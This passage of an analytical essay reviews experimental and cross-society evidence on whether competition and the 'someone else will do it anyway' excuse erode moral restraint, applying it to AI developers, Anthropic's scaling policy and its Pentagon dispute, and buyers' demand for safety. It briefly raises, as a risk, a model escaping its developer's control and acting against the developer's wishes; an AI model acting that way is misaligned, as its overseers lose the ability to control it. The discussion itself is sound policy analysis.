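Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, may have found the reason for the disagreement. They pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and corrected for publication bias. On a measure very similar to Cohen's d, they estimated the licensing effect at 0.51 when people were observed and about zero when they were not. People seem to rely on a good reputation more than on a good opinion of themselves. That makes licensing a doubtful explanation for the Zurich results, since participants made their choices at computer terminals, without much of an audience. Licensing fits a company better, since a developer known for its caution might expect outsiders to forgive one hurried release.

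Whatever the cause, wavering is a problem for safety. A developer must decide how much testing is enough each time it finishes a model, and a single bad decision could cause a catastrophe. Its lowest standard over ten releases may therefore matter more than its usual one. The lowest-price column exaggerates how far people's typical standards dropped, but it matches that danger more closely.

### Forty-five experiments on competition

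The mouse and leprosy experiments are about markets, which are not the same as contests between rivals. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether competition affects moral behavior, and how much the answer depends on the design of the experiment. They invited research teams to design online experiments, each with a competitive and a non-competitive version. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, the organisers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered a working experiment. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs, about 400 to each.

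In one design, participants had five minutes to solve puzzles and then reported how many they had solved. They earned 10 pence for each one they reported. In the competitive version they earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent, so competition increased the reward for lying. If people lied more in that version, the larger reward alone could explain it.

Another design separated the contest from the moral choice. Participants positioned sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the best of 25 people won £10. Afterwards everyone decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. Giving cost the same in both versions and did not affect who won. If people who had competed gave less, the contest would have made them care less about giving, at least for a few minutes, which is closer to a change in values.

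Pooling all 45 designs gave an effect of d = −0.086 (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027), meaning that competition made behavior slightly less moral. If moral behavior follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who faced competition would behave less morally than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52 times in 100.

Results varied widely between designs. By the study's strict standard of statistical significance, competition worsened behavior in four designs and improved it in one. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about three designs out of ten. In about a quarter, it would worsen behavior by more than what is conventionally called a "small" effect.

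The 95% range for a single one of these designs runs from −0.477 to 0.308, so one team might find that competition lowers moral standards and another that it raises them, without either making a mistake. Even with unlimited participants, the range would only narrow to between −0.415 and 0.246, because most of the spread comes from the choice of design. The same caution applies to the mouse experiment and its retest, each of which used essentially one design.

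Even the small average may be a little too large. Before any data came in, the teams had rated one another's designs. The evidence for a harmful effect passed the study's looser threshold in the lower-rated half of the designs but not in the higher-rated half. However, half the designs provide much less evidence than the full set, and across the full set Huber and colleagues found no clear relation between rating and result. In four designs, people dropped out at different rates in the two versions, which can distort a comparison. Excluding those four reduces the effect to −0.066.

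Whether the effect is larger when misconduct helps people win is especially relevant to AI. Misconduct helped in 26 of the 45 designs. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect between those designs and the other 19, but they warn that the comparison has little statistical power. The average therefore mixes incentive effects with something more like value change, in proportions not yet known.

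Losing may reduce honesty more than competing does. In Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?*, a researcher from one of the teams describes an experiment in which two people competed at guessing numbers and then each played a separate game that tested their honesty. The overall effect of competition on honesty was about −0.1 and not statistically significant. A separate analysis of winners and losers found that winners were as honest as before, while losers had become more dishonest (d = −0.34). The team had not planned this analysis in advance and nobody had replicated it, so the finding is tentative. Weak teams in *Racing to the Precipice* take risks in order to win, whereas the losers in this experiment were dishonest after the contest had ended. If the finding holds up, developers that have fallen behind would deserve extra scrutiny even when cutting corners gains them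 nothing.

The effect of competition may also depend on its rules. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange*, an experimental paper from 2026, reviews studies in which competition made people more trustworthy because their partners could see their past behavior and choose someone else. An average over many experimental designs would hide such differences. It would also be a poor guide to any particular industry, where what customers can see may differ greatly from what they can see in the typical experiment.

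### From experiments to companies

These experiments cannot detect selection, because the experimenters decide who competes and nobody goes bankrupt or loses investors for being too scrupulous. An industry's standards could therefore fall even if every experiment found no effect on anyone's conduct.

The experiments are also a poor guide to the size of incentive effects. A bonus of 70 pence tempts some people to exaggerate their score, while a company deciding whether to finish its tests may have billions of dollars at stake. Incentives generally grow with the money involved, so competition could affect AI developers more than the small average in the 45-design study suggests. Larger stakes could also weaken the effect, because the possible harm is larger too, and someone who would give up a stranger's surgery for CHF 10 might still refuse to risk a disaster.

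The participants in these experiments, who were students in Bonn, Innsbruck and Zurich and volunteers on a paid survey site, differ from the people who run AI companies. Some AI executives joined the industry because they were worried about its dangers, and others because they wanted to win. Executives also decide in groups, with lawyers, boards and safety teams around them. Huber and colleagues note that their participants competed online with strangers and might have cared more about beating someone they knew. Leaders of rival AI companies often know one another.

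The finding that best applies to AI developers is that people can break a norm they recognise. Before running the leprosy experiment, Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other students to predict how most people would judge someone who took CHF 20 instead of letting the surgery go ahead. All but one expected disapproval. Yet among the participants who then faced the decision once, outside any market, 62% would take CHF 20 or less. If that many people break an almost unanimous norm for so little money, then executives' agreement that thorough testing is right is weak evidence that they will do it under pressure. The experiment also shows that people can break such a norm without competition, so an AI developer that cuts its tests short might have done the same without rivals.

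### Evidence from whole societies

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, which is too short to test Fred Hirsch's worry that markets use up the restraint they inherited over generations. The evidence on that timescale comes from comparing societies, and most of it suggests the opposite.

Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, compared how people, mostly in small-scale societies, played games about sharing money. People treated others more fairly where they were more involved in markets. One common game of this kind is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* lists several studies with similar findings, though the support in one was weak.

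Societies that trade a lot differ from others in many ways, so a comparison within communities is more convincing. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) quotes a study of 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some villagers take part in the market economy and others do not. Both groups had a chance to break rules for gain. The market participants treated anonymous strangers better than the non-participants did, and the non-participants treated people from their own village better than strangers. This matters for AI safety because most of the people an AI disaster would hurt are strangers to the developer. But people choose whether to work in the market, and those who already treat strangers fairly may be more likely to join it.

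In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies, counting how many concepts in each society's traditional stories related to trade and money and how many related to morality. Societies with a market score one standard deviation higher scored between 0.29 and 0.44 standard deviations higher on helpfulness, trust, fairness towards everyone and moral emotions such as guilt. The link also held between neighbouring societies less than 100 kilometres apart. Summarising this research for the IMF (2025), Enke wrote that universal values tend to thrive where people commonly trade with strangers.

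To test whether markets came first, Enke used two geographic features that encouraged trade: closeness to old trade routes and varied natural environments nearby. If these features affected morality only by creating markets, a link between them and morality would show that markets had shaped it. Enke found such a link but calls the evidence tentative.

The assumption is open to doubt because trade routes also spread religion. Enke's measure of trade routes comes from research on how trade helped to spread Islam. Enke also finds that societies with a moralising god score higher on all four moral measures, so religion could account for some of the apparent effect of trade. When Enke relies on geography alone, the estimated effect on fairness towards everyone rises from about 0.4 to at least 1.3. Random error in the folklore scores could explain some of that increase, but so could other influences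 that spread along the same routes. The method also counts words without regard to context, so a tale in which greed is rewarded can raise a society's fairness score if it mentions fairness.

These findings contradict the mouse experiment less directly than they seem to. Falk and Szech accept that complex markets may depend on trust and cooperation and therefore be found where those are common, but they maintain that a particular transaction can still weaken people's restraint. Enke measured how prominent trade and money were in a society's stories. He did not measure how hard sellers competed, and every AI developer already works in a society with plenty of both trade and money.

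## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

People who do harm for money often admit the harm but say a competitor would do it anyway. In 2016, British members of parliament tried to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then a government minister, replied that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled" by Western countries with fewer scruples. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him and Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide Enron's losses. Fastow said the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it".

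Both men were describing the replacement excuse, the argument that refusing is pointless because someone else will do the harmful thing anyway. The argument is about consequences, since a refusal that changes nothing leaves the refuser worse off and helps nobody. Someone who thinks taking part in a harmful act is wrong whatever others do can reject the excuse without disputing the facts, but anyone who judges acts by their results has to ask whether refusing would change anything.

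### What a refusal prevents

Suppose an AI developer can earn $10 million from a sale that would cause outsiders $100 million of harm on average. If it refuses, a rival will make the sale instead and cause 80% of that harm. Refusing therefore prevents $20 million of harm at a cost of $10 million, so a developer that cared about outsiders' losses as much as its own would still refuse. The argument that someone else will do it anyway would justify the sale only if the rival caused more than 90% of the harm.

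In general, refusing does more good than it costs when

(1 − share of harm replaced) × harm > profit.

In Falk and colleagues' model, if there is an 80% chance that someone else will do the harm anyway, a person takes the money unless the harm weighs on them more than five times as much as the profit. The same is true for someone who is unsure whether refusing will matter and puts the chance at one in five.

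The result also depends on how the rival responds.

| After the developer refuses | Remaining harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The rival replaces all of the harm | $100 million | None |
| The rival replaces 80% | $80 million | $20 million |
| The rival replaces 80%, but has a one-in-ten chance of refusing too | $72 million | $28 million |
| The rival makes 80% of the sales, with a product 30% more harmful | $104 million | None (harm rises by $4 million) |

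The excuse is therefore strongest when a rival has a close substitute ready and nobody would follow the refuser's example. It is weaker if the rival would replace only some of the sales or needs time to build a substitute. A six-month delay, for example, gives people six months to prepare defences. The last row shows Johnson's version of the argument, in which the replacement is worse than the original. If the rival replaces 80% of the sales, its product must be more than 25% more harmful per sale for a refusal to increase total harm.

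Suppose these two developers are the only possible suppliers, and if one refused, the other would cause 80% of the harm it avoided. Each can truthfully say that refusing alone would prevent only a fifth of the harm it would otherwise cause, even though they would prevent all the harm if both refused.

### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and colleagues put people in this position using the mouse experiment's choice between €10 and a mouse's life. In the comparison group, probably the same one as in Falk and Szech's market experiment, 124 people decided alone and 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with each group responsible for eight mice. Everyone who chose the money received €10, but if even one person chose it, all eight mice were killed. In these groups 58.6% took the money, including at least one person in every group, so all the groups' mice died.

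The groups in this experiment diffused responsibility without creating competition. Several people could each cause the harm, so none of them had to feel that it was their doing, but what one person earned did not depend on anyone else. The people who thought their refusal was least likely to matter were the most likely to take the money.

The difference between deciding alone and deciding in a group is only just statistically significant, but a separate experiment gives firmer support. People chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. The money was taken by 39.7% of people deciding alone and 58.3% of people in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled all eight donations. When the groups learned what had happened and chose again, their share rose to about 71%, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed.

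Other groups chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had cancelled the donations, about 95% of those who followed took the money. In the first round, the people who chose first behaved much like people deciding alone, and 43% of them took the money. In the second round 77% did, after most had seen that holding back achieved nothing. AI developers also release their models one after another, so a developer that holds back and sees its rivals release anyway may be less willing to hold back next time.

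Some people resist this excuse. In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of participants who were certain that their refusal would not save any mice still turned down the money.

### A market that two traders could supply

In a real market, when a scrupulous seller gives up business, a willing one can often take it over. The earlier experiments on morals in markets ruled this out by letting each person trade only once. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) removed that limit in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*.

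Their markets had five buyers and five sellers, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The buyer and seller had €3.80 to divide in the earliest trades, but only €0.20 in the last. In one version, each person could trade one unit, so anyone who abstained reduced the number of possible trades. In a larger version, each person could trade three units. In the unrestricted version, anyone could trade all 15 units, so one willing buyer and one willing seller could have cancelled every donation.

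| Limit on each trader | Possible trades completed | Traders who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three units | 78.3% | 32% |
| No effective limit | 99% | 83% |

In the unrestricted market, the last three trades together earned the traders €0.60 and cost UNICEF €4.50.

Most people joined in the trading, although selection could have produced this result without them. When asked individually, people wanted an average of €1.42 to cancel one donation, but a minority hardly cared about it and could have made all the trades that the others turned down. For the least profitable trades, 94% of the less scrupulous half were active, as were 72% of the more scrupulous half.

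Ziegler and colleagues then formed groups only of people whose scruples were close to the median, and told the participants this. These groups still completed 99.8% of the possible trades, so removing the most callous traders made no difference to the harm done.

The experiment therefore shows that a market can reach its most harmful outcome without selection. It provides less evidence of how strong selection would have been if the scrupulous traders had kept to their principles, although under these rules two callous traders would have been enough to produce that outcome. As in the earlier experiments, no careful trader could go out of business.

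A further test showed that expecting to be replaced makes people more likely to try to trade. Before the thirteenth trade, the experimenters showed some traders an earlier session in which many people had been active at that point, and others one in which nobody had been. The first group expected about 7.3 of the other nine traders to be active, and the second about 3.6. Among the traders who moved first, 70% of those expecting more activity tried to trade, compared with 44% of those expecting less.

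The study also reopens the dispute about the mouse experiment. Even in the one-unit market, 89% of people cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less at least once in four rounds, compared with 59% of people who made the same choice alone four times. Both groups had four rounds, so repetition cannot explain the gap. Bartling and colleagues found no such gap in their leprosy experiment, but they tested bargaining between two people, whereas Ziegler's traders had rivals. Ziegler and colleagues had not registered their comparison in advance, and the gap in the first round alone was only about 13 percentage points and weakly significant.

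### Whether a norm can block the excuse

Across the experiments, 841 of 1,022 participants judged it inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of donating €1.50. People who had just traded in the unrestricted market condemned the trades about as much as people from the restricted markets did. The extra harm came from people breaking a norm they still accepted, which looks more like an effect of incentives than a change in values. The one sign that the norm itself had shifted was that participants found the same act somewhat less inappropriate in a market than in an individual choice.

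Other experiments suggest that a social norm can sometimes keep people from using the replacement excuse. The working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) concluded that people do not use the excuse when a norm classifies the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) more cautiously describes the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

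That caution is sensible given Ziegler's results, where a norm that most people recognised stopped almost nobody. The norm was not weak, since participants on average rated cancelling a donation as "somewhat" inappropriate or worse. But about 18% of participants did not judge it inappropriate to take the money, and the traders were anonymous, so breaking the norm could not damage anyone's reputation. A norm might restrain people more where everyone shares it and can see who breaks it. If so, even if AI developers agree that testing is good practice, their agreement would do little to counter the excuse as long as they can skip tests unseen.

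### True replacement and convenient belief

A developer that wants to release a model has an interest in believing that its rivals are reckless. In the laboratory, however, people seem to have been fairly honest with themselves. Participants in the groups of eight greatly overestimated the chance that their own refusal would matter, whereas someone looking for an excuse would underestimate it. Onlookers with no stake in the choice made similar estimates. In Ziegler's experiment, too, onlookers and traders expected about the same amount of trading.

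The belief was also partly self-fulfilling, since many people traded only because they expected everyone else to. An outsider would have thought all ten traders were callous, when most of them had scruples. The traders seem to have made this mistake too. In the earlier version of *Morals in multi-unit markets* (2020, revised 2022), people who had traded several units came away too pessimistic about one another's morals. AI developers could misread each other in the same way, taking a rival's hurried release as proof that the rival doesn't care about safety.

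Repeating an excuse may gradually change what people value. Danzer and Holzmann find that excuses of this kind affect people's beliefs about how common selfish behavior is and how acceptable others find it. They also find that these excuses make consuming selfishly feel less wrong. A company that at first matched its rivals reluctantly might come to see nothing wrong with doing so.

Replacement can also do harm when no one uses it as an excuse. Holzmann (2026) let other consumers consume what a participant gave up. Total harm rose, apparently because others did step in and not because people expected them to. A careful developer in that position could keep to its safety standards and still see little improvement overall.

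If a company is right that a rival would replace it, it should be able to name the rival, say how close a substitute the rival would offer and when, and say what evidence would change its own mind. The claim "If we don't, China will" includes none of these details.

### Anthropic's argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a detailed version of the replacement argument to explain why the company no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Like Johnson, Anthropic claims both that others would fill the gap and that they would be worse.

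How much harm a developer prevents by stopping depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, which a rival could supply, so a pause by a careful developer may prevent very little. The risk of a model escaping its own developer's control may instead add up across the companies running such models. If it does, a company that stops removes its share of the risk, unless its rivals speed up enough to make up for it.

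Formal models of AI races differ in a similar way. In Polborn's model, the least restrained developer determines the danger, so extra care by anyone else achieves nothing and the excuse is true. But in the earlier two-firm example, one firm's binding promise to slow down led its rival to slow down too, which reduced the risk. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone leaves out this possible effect on rivals, although the company hopes to influence the industry by example in other ways.

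The policy still commits Anthropic to delay when a competitor is least likely to take its place. If Anthropic has a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions, delaying if necessary, but only when every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, so one careless competitor is enough to release it from that promise. If every developer adopted the same rule, they could all proceed because each expected the others to, like the traders in Ziegler's unrestricted market.

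Anthropic has taken some precautions against believing this argument because it is convenient. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and its independent trust must both approve the decision. When it judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These rules make the excuse harder to use casually, but Anthropic still makes the comparison itself and can leave sensitive details out of the public version.

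It also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". There is a case for changing a promise before having to break it, but this promise was changed because of a forecast of what rivals would do. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objects that the companies helped to create the race they now cite. He told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Rivals' recklessness is a weaker excuse for a developer that could have helped to bind them by law and chose not to.

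### The Pentagon contract

Two days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic itself refused to let the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The department already used Claude widely for work such as intelligence analysis, and Anthropic was willing to continue that work.

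OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks late the following night. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reported that the agreement had the same two safety conditions Anthropic had insisted on. Mowshowitz, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, thought OpenAI seemed to have accepted the language Anthropic had rejected as not meaningful.

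OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes contract terms that explain how both descriptions could arise. OpenAI names both uses as red lines, but the contract allows the Department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It prohibits the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or the Department's own policy requires human control. Its original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Anthropic wanted to exclude both uses outright, while OpenAI accepted limits that depended largely on existing law and policy.

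OpenAI argues that its agreement is nonetheless the safer one, with more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier contract. It supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. In its view, fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. It also says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes to those rules would not let the Department widen its use of the models. These measures offer real protection if they work, but outsiders cannot easily check how they operate on a classified network.

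The episode is strong evidence that a rival will step in quickly, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's refusal changed nothing. Moving a department's work onto another company's models takes longer than the one night it took to sign the deal. The terms also changed within days. On March 2, OpenAI announced new wording that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. It said the Department had also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

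OpenAI presented the new wording as a clarification of principles that it and the Department already shared. Anthropic's refusal had drawn public attention to these uses, so it may well have helped bring about the change, though the timing alone can't prove it. If it did, the refusal had some effect through the company that replaced Anthropic. OpenAI had also asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic.

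Refusing cost Anthropic more than the lost business. Amodei confirmed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the Department had formally designated the company a risk to the national security supply chain. He said that the designation left the vast majority of Anthropic's customers unaffected and that the company would challenge it in court. In the earlier arithmetic, a penalty like this adds to the $10 million cost of refusing. If a customer can raise that cost above $20 million, a developer facing 80% replacement has a reason to give in even if it counts every dollar of harm to outsiders as its own.

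## Whether buyers reward responsible sellers

In the vaccine markets that Ziegler and colleagues ran, every trade did harm, so people who objected could only refuse to trade and let somebody else do it. Most real buyers can instead choose a more responsible seller, for example by buying fair-trade chocolate rather than the ordinary kind. If enough buyers pay extra for products that don't harm third parties, less careful sellers lose business, and competition pushes the industry towards care.

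### A market with a harmless product

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built a market of this kind in the laboratory. A 2013 working paper by Bartling and Weber, under the same title, describes the Swiss part of the experiment in detail. Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders. Every seller set a price and offered one of two products, both worth 50 points to a buyer. The harmful product cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander, while the harmless one cost 10 points to make. Buyers arrived one at a time and bought at most one product each, so at least one seller sold nothing each round. The market ran for 24 rounds, and offers were anonymous, so no seller could build a reputation.

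Harmless products made up 44% of what people bought. Their share started at 50% and then stayed between 42% and 46%. If everyone cared only about money, sellers would offer only the harmful product and compete its price down to zero.

Buyers paid more for the harmless product, but not enough to cover the extra 10 points it cost to produce. The premium averaged 2.7 points in the first six rounds and 4.8 in the last six. By the end, a buyer could spare a bystander a loss of 60 points by paying about 5 more, but most purchases were still of the harmful product. Sellers of the harmless product earned about 5 points less per sale, so its sales depended on sellers' scruples as well as buyers'. Responsible sellers have done better in other experimental markets. *Consumer Social Responsibility* (Pigors and Rockenbach, 2015) found that responsible suppliers facing competition made significantly higher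 profits, as long as they didn't charge too much.

Bartling and Weber then added two more sellers. Prices fell, and the harmless share rose to 54%. The rise was not statistically significant, and with only 13 markets in the comparison, a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. They suggest that lower prices left buyers with more money to spend on acting responsibly. Bartling told Le Goff, in *Sustainable Consumption*, that people who made a surprising amount of money in the experiments became more willing to act responsibly, which supports Shleifer's assumption that people spend more on ethical behavior as they get richer. But the money buyers save under competition comes from sellers. Once the harmful product sells for almost nothing, a seller can no longer absorb half the cost of the harmless one, and buyers have to pay all of it.

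In other markets, buyers at first saw only prices and had to click a button to learn which products were harmful. They clicked 73% of the time when it was free and 42% of the time when it cost one point. The share of harmless products was about 40% either way, probably because the buyers who skipped the information would not have acted on it. The information was always accurate, though, and buyers cannot assume that about a company's claims for its own product.

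The study is also relevant to the dispute over the mouse experiment. People outside the market chose from the same 24 menus of payoffs, described without words such as "price" or "product", and they picked the harmless option slightly more often than buyers did. Repetition explained the gap in the leprosy experiment, but it cannot explain this one because both groups made 24 decisions. The market still seems to have a small effect, although the difference in wording may explain some of the gap.

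FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful repeat of the basic result, by a team that again included Bartling. In that experiment, it made little difference whether the harm was concentrated or spread out.

### Switzerland, China and eight minutes of talk

In China, 16% of the products people bought were harmless, compared with 44% and 48% in two Swiss studies. Yet Swiss and Chinese participants showed the same concern for others when they chose outside a market. The gap therefore seems to come from what people consider acceptable when buying and selling. Bartling told Le Goff that the team had expected a stronger profit motive in a younger market economy, but a comparison of two countries cannot establish whether that explains the gap. The results do show that a survey of how much buyers care about strangers could poorly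 predict what they will buy.

In *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (2022; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024), Bartling, Valero and colleagues tested whether discussion could change this. Before trading, participants had eight minutes in an online chat to discuss whether it was appropriate to trade the harmful product.

| Who discussed it | Harmless share, Switzerland | Harmless share, China |
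|---|---|---|
| Nobody | about 50% | 15% |
| Everyone, before learning their roles | 96% | 59% |
| Everyone, after learning their roles | 87% | 49% |
| Only buyers and sellers, after learning their roles | 92% | 37% |

Buyers and sellers shifted substantially towards the harmless product after talking with one another, even though they knew they stood to gain and the people they could hurt took no part in the discussion. Talking after several rounds of trading worked about as well as talking at the start. Discussion seems to have worked largely by changing what people expected of one another, though in China writing down one's thoughts in private was about as effective.

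In *Public Discourse, Norm Adherence, and Socially Responsible Behavior*, Arregui Alegria, Gokmen and van Veldhuizen (2025) let people opt out of the discussion or leave early. Most still took part, but the discussion led to only a slight improvement when both sides of the market joined in, and none when only one side did. Public debate about AI safety is also voluntary, and many of the companies that buy AI take no part in it, so the large numbers in the table are probably a poor forecast of its effect.

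### When stronger competition leaves standards unchanged

Dewatripont and Tirole use a model to explain why adding sellers might do no damage. Everyone in the model can care about outsiders. Buyers who do will pay more for a cleaner product, workers will accept lower wages to make it, investors will accept lower returns, and sellers will give up some profit.

Take a precaution that prevents $1 of harm to outsiders for each unit sold. Suppose buyers would pay 30 cents more for it, workers and investors would together accept 10 cents less, and the seller's own conscience values it at 20 cents. These add up to 60 cents, so the seller takes the precaution if it costs less than that. In general, a seller keeps adding precautions until

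(seller's weight + workers' weight + investors' weight + buyers' weight) × harm prevented by a little more care = cost of a little more care,

with harm and cost both measured per unit sold. Each weight is the number of cents that a group would give up to prevent a dollar of harm, so in the example the weights are 0.2 for the seller, 0.1 for workers and investors together and 0.3 for buyers.

This condition does not depend on the number of rivals. A seller that adds the precaution can raise its price by the 30 cents that buyers think it is worth. Customers then have no new reason to switch to or from that seller, so it weighs the cost against the benefit on the same sales as before.

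Dewatripont and Tirole also describe the effect of competition as two forces that cancel each other out. Where customers prefer a seller that cuts corners, more competition makes it easier for a seller to win customers by cutting them. But competition also reduces the profit on each customer, so the seller gains less from winning one.

Under this result, competition does not lower the standard, but the standard may still be too low. In the example, no seller takes a precaution that costs 80 cents, although it would prevent $1 of harm. The standard is lower still if buyers cannot see what sellers do. If they have a one-in-three chance of finding out, their 30 cents counts for only 10, and the most a seller will spend falls from 60 cents to 40.

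Even buyers who fully account for the harm to outsiders may still buy too much. When one person buys less of a harmful product, its price drops slightly and other people buy more. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, show that buyers who understand this still consume too much, because each correctly expects others to buy some of what they give up, which is the same reasoning as the replacement excuse.

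### When the result fails

The cancellation happens only if prices can change. If a regulator fixes the price, sellers can compete for customers only through their conduct. More competition then raises standards if customers value care and lowers them if customers want sellers to be lax, as patients seeking opioids do.

Prices also stop falling when they reach cost. Suppose the seller in the example faces a rival with no conscience, which spends only the 40 cents that buyers, workers and investors will support. The careful seller can keep spending 60 cents while profits are comfortable. When competition becomes intense enough, it would lose money at that standard and has to cut its spending to 40. Not-for-profits also come down to 40. Competition therefore removes the spending that came from the seller's own conscience and leaves what buyers, workers and investors support. In a competitive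 enough market, a developer that set out to be more careful than its rivals would be only as careful as its customers, staff and investors made it.

*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) takes a more pessimistic view of the same model. It argues that markets pass on moral values imperfectly, which leads to too little care even when some suppliers are highly ethical, and that competition then drives those suppliers out. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that highly ethical suppliers may need protection, so the disagreement is partly about whether such cases are exceptional or typical.

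The assumption that care costs a certain amount per unit sold is a more serious problem for AI. Two months of testing costs about the same whether a model serves a thousand customers or a million, while the total extra that buyers pay for safety grows with sales. A developer that loses half its customers to a new rival collects half as much extra to pay for the same tests. Competition can therefore lower safety standards even when prices can adjust and nobody cares less about safety.

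### What buyers of AI pay for

Some of the harms from AI fall on the buyer. For example, a model can invent a figure in a bank's accounts or leak a hospital's records. Other harms fall on outsiders, as when someone uses a model to help build a weapon, or when a developer loses control of a model that is acting against the developer's wishes. A bank has a selfish reason to pay for protection against errors and leaks, but it would pay to protect outsiders only out of conscience or because the law required it.

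The evidence that business customers want safety mostly concerns harm to the customers themselves. Kahn reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (December 2025) that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the software company towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Anthropic's head of the Americas told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask.

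Harm to buyers and harm to the public overlap. Customers felt that it was harder to trick Claude into giving out company secrets, hate speech or instructions for a biological weapon. A bank would be embarrassed if the chatbot on its website produced any of these, and a safeguard that prevents the embarrassment may also stop a terrorist. But the bank has no reason to mind if the developer sells a less guarded version to somebody else, and even less reason to ask what might go wrong at the developer before a model goes on sale.

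Customers pay more for Claude than for its rivals, but the premium is hard to interpret. Kahn found that Claude was winning business largely because it performed better, above all at writing code, and that most companies would pay extra for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. The design company Figma chose Claude for the quality of the code it writes. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some of its office software to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Anthropic's sales therefore show that a company with a reputation for caution can thrive, but they do not show that customers are paying for caution. Testing that would require two equally capable models, one of which protected outsiders better and cost more.

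Fortune (2026) argued in August that Amodei's warnings about AI had worked on one audience, mainly engineers, safety researchers, investors and business buyers. That is a judgment about the audience's sympathies, and the participants in China showed that sympathies can be a poor predictor of purchases.

Buyers have occasionally rewarded or punished sellers over harms that would fall on other people. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic lost a customer that wanted fewer limits, while its app climbed the download charts. The downloads suggest that some of the public approved, but installing an app is a much smaller commitment than paying a premium on every purchase.

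The type of customer may matter as much as the customer's principles. Amodei told Kahn that companies serving consumers tend to rely on advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive, while businesses value reliability. This is a fair argument for selling to businesses, though Amodei has an interest in making it because his company already does. But the argument concerns harm to users, and is little evidence of whether a business would pay to prevent a catastrophe.

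### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's leaders hope that a careful developer can get its rivals to match its standards, which they call a "race to the top". In one version of this claim, customers prefer safer models, so rivals have to improve or lose sales. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has argued that the market will reward safe AI. *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, Briefly's summary of a WIRED report, quotes her as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" That is surely true, but buyers in the Zurich market didn't have to ask for a harmful product either, only to choose the cheaper one.

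The other version relies on example. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the transcript of a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei said that Anthropic was the first developer to publish a responsible scaling policy and that the other companies followed within months. That sequence fits his claim that they copied Anthropic, although they may also have been responding to the same public worries. He did not say that customers had asked for these policies. Publishing a policy also costs much less than delaying a product, so rivals may adopt similar policies without being willing to delay their products.

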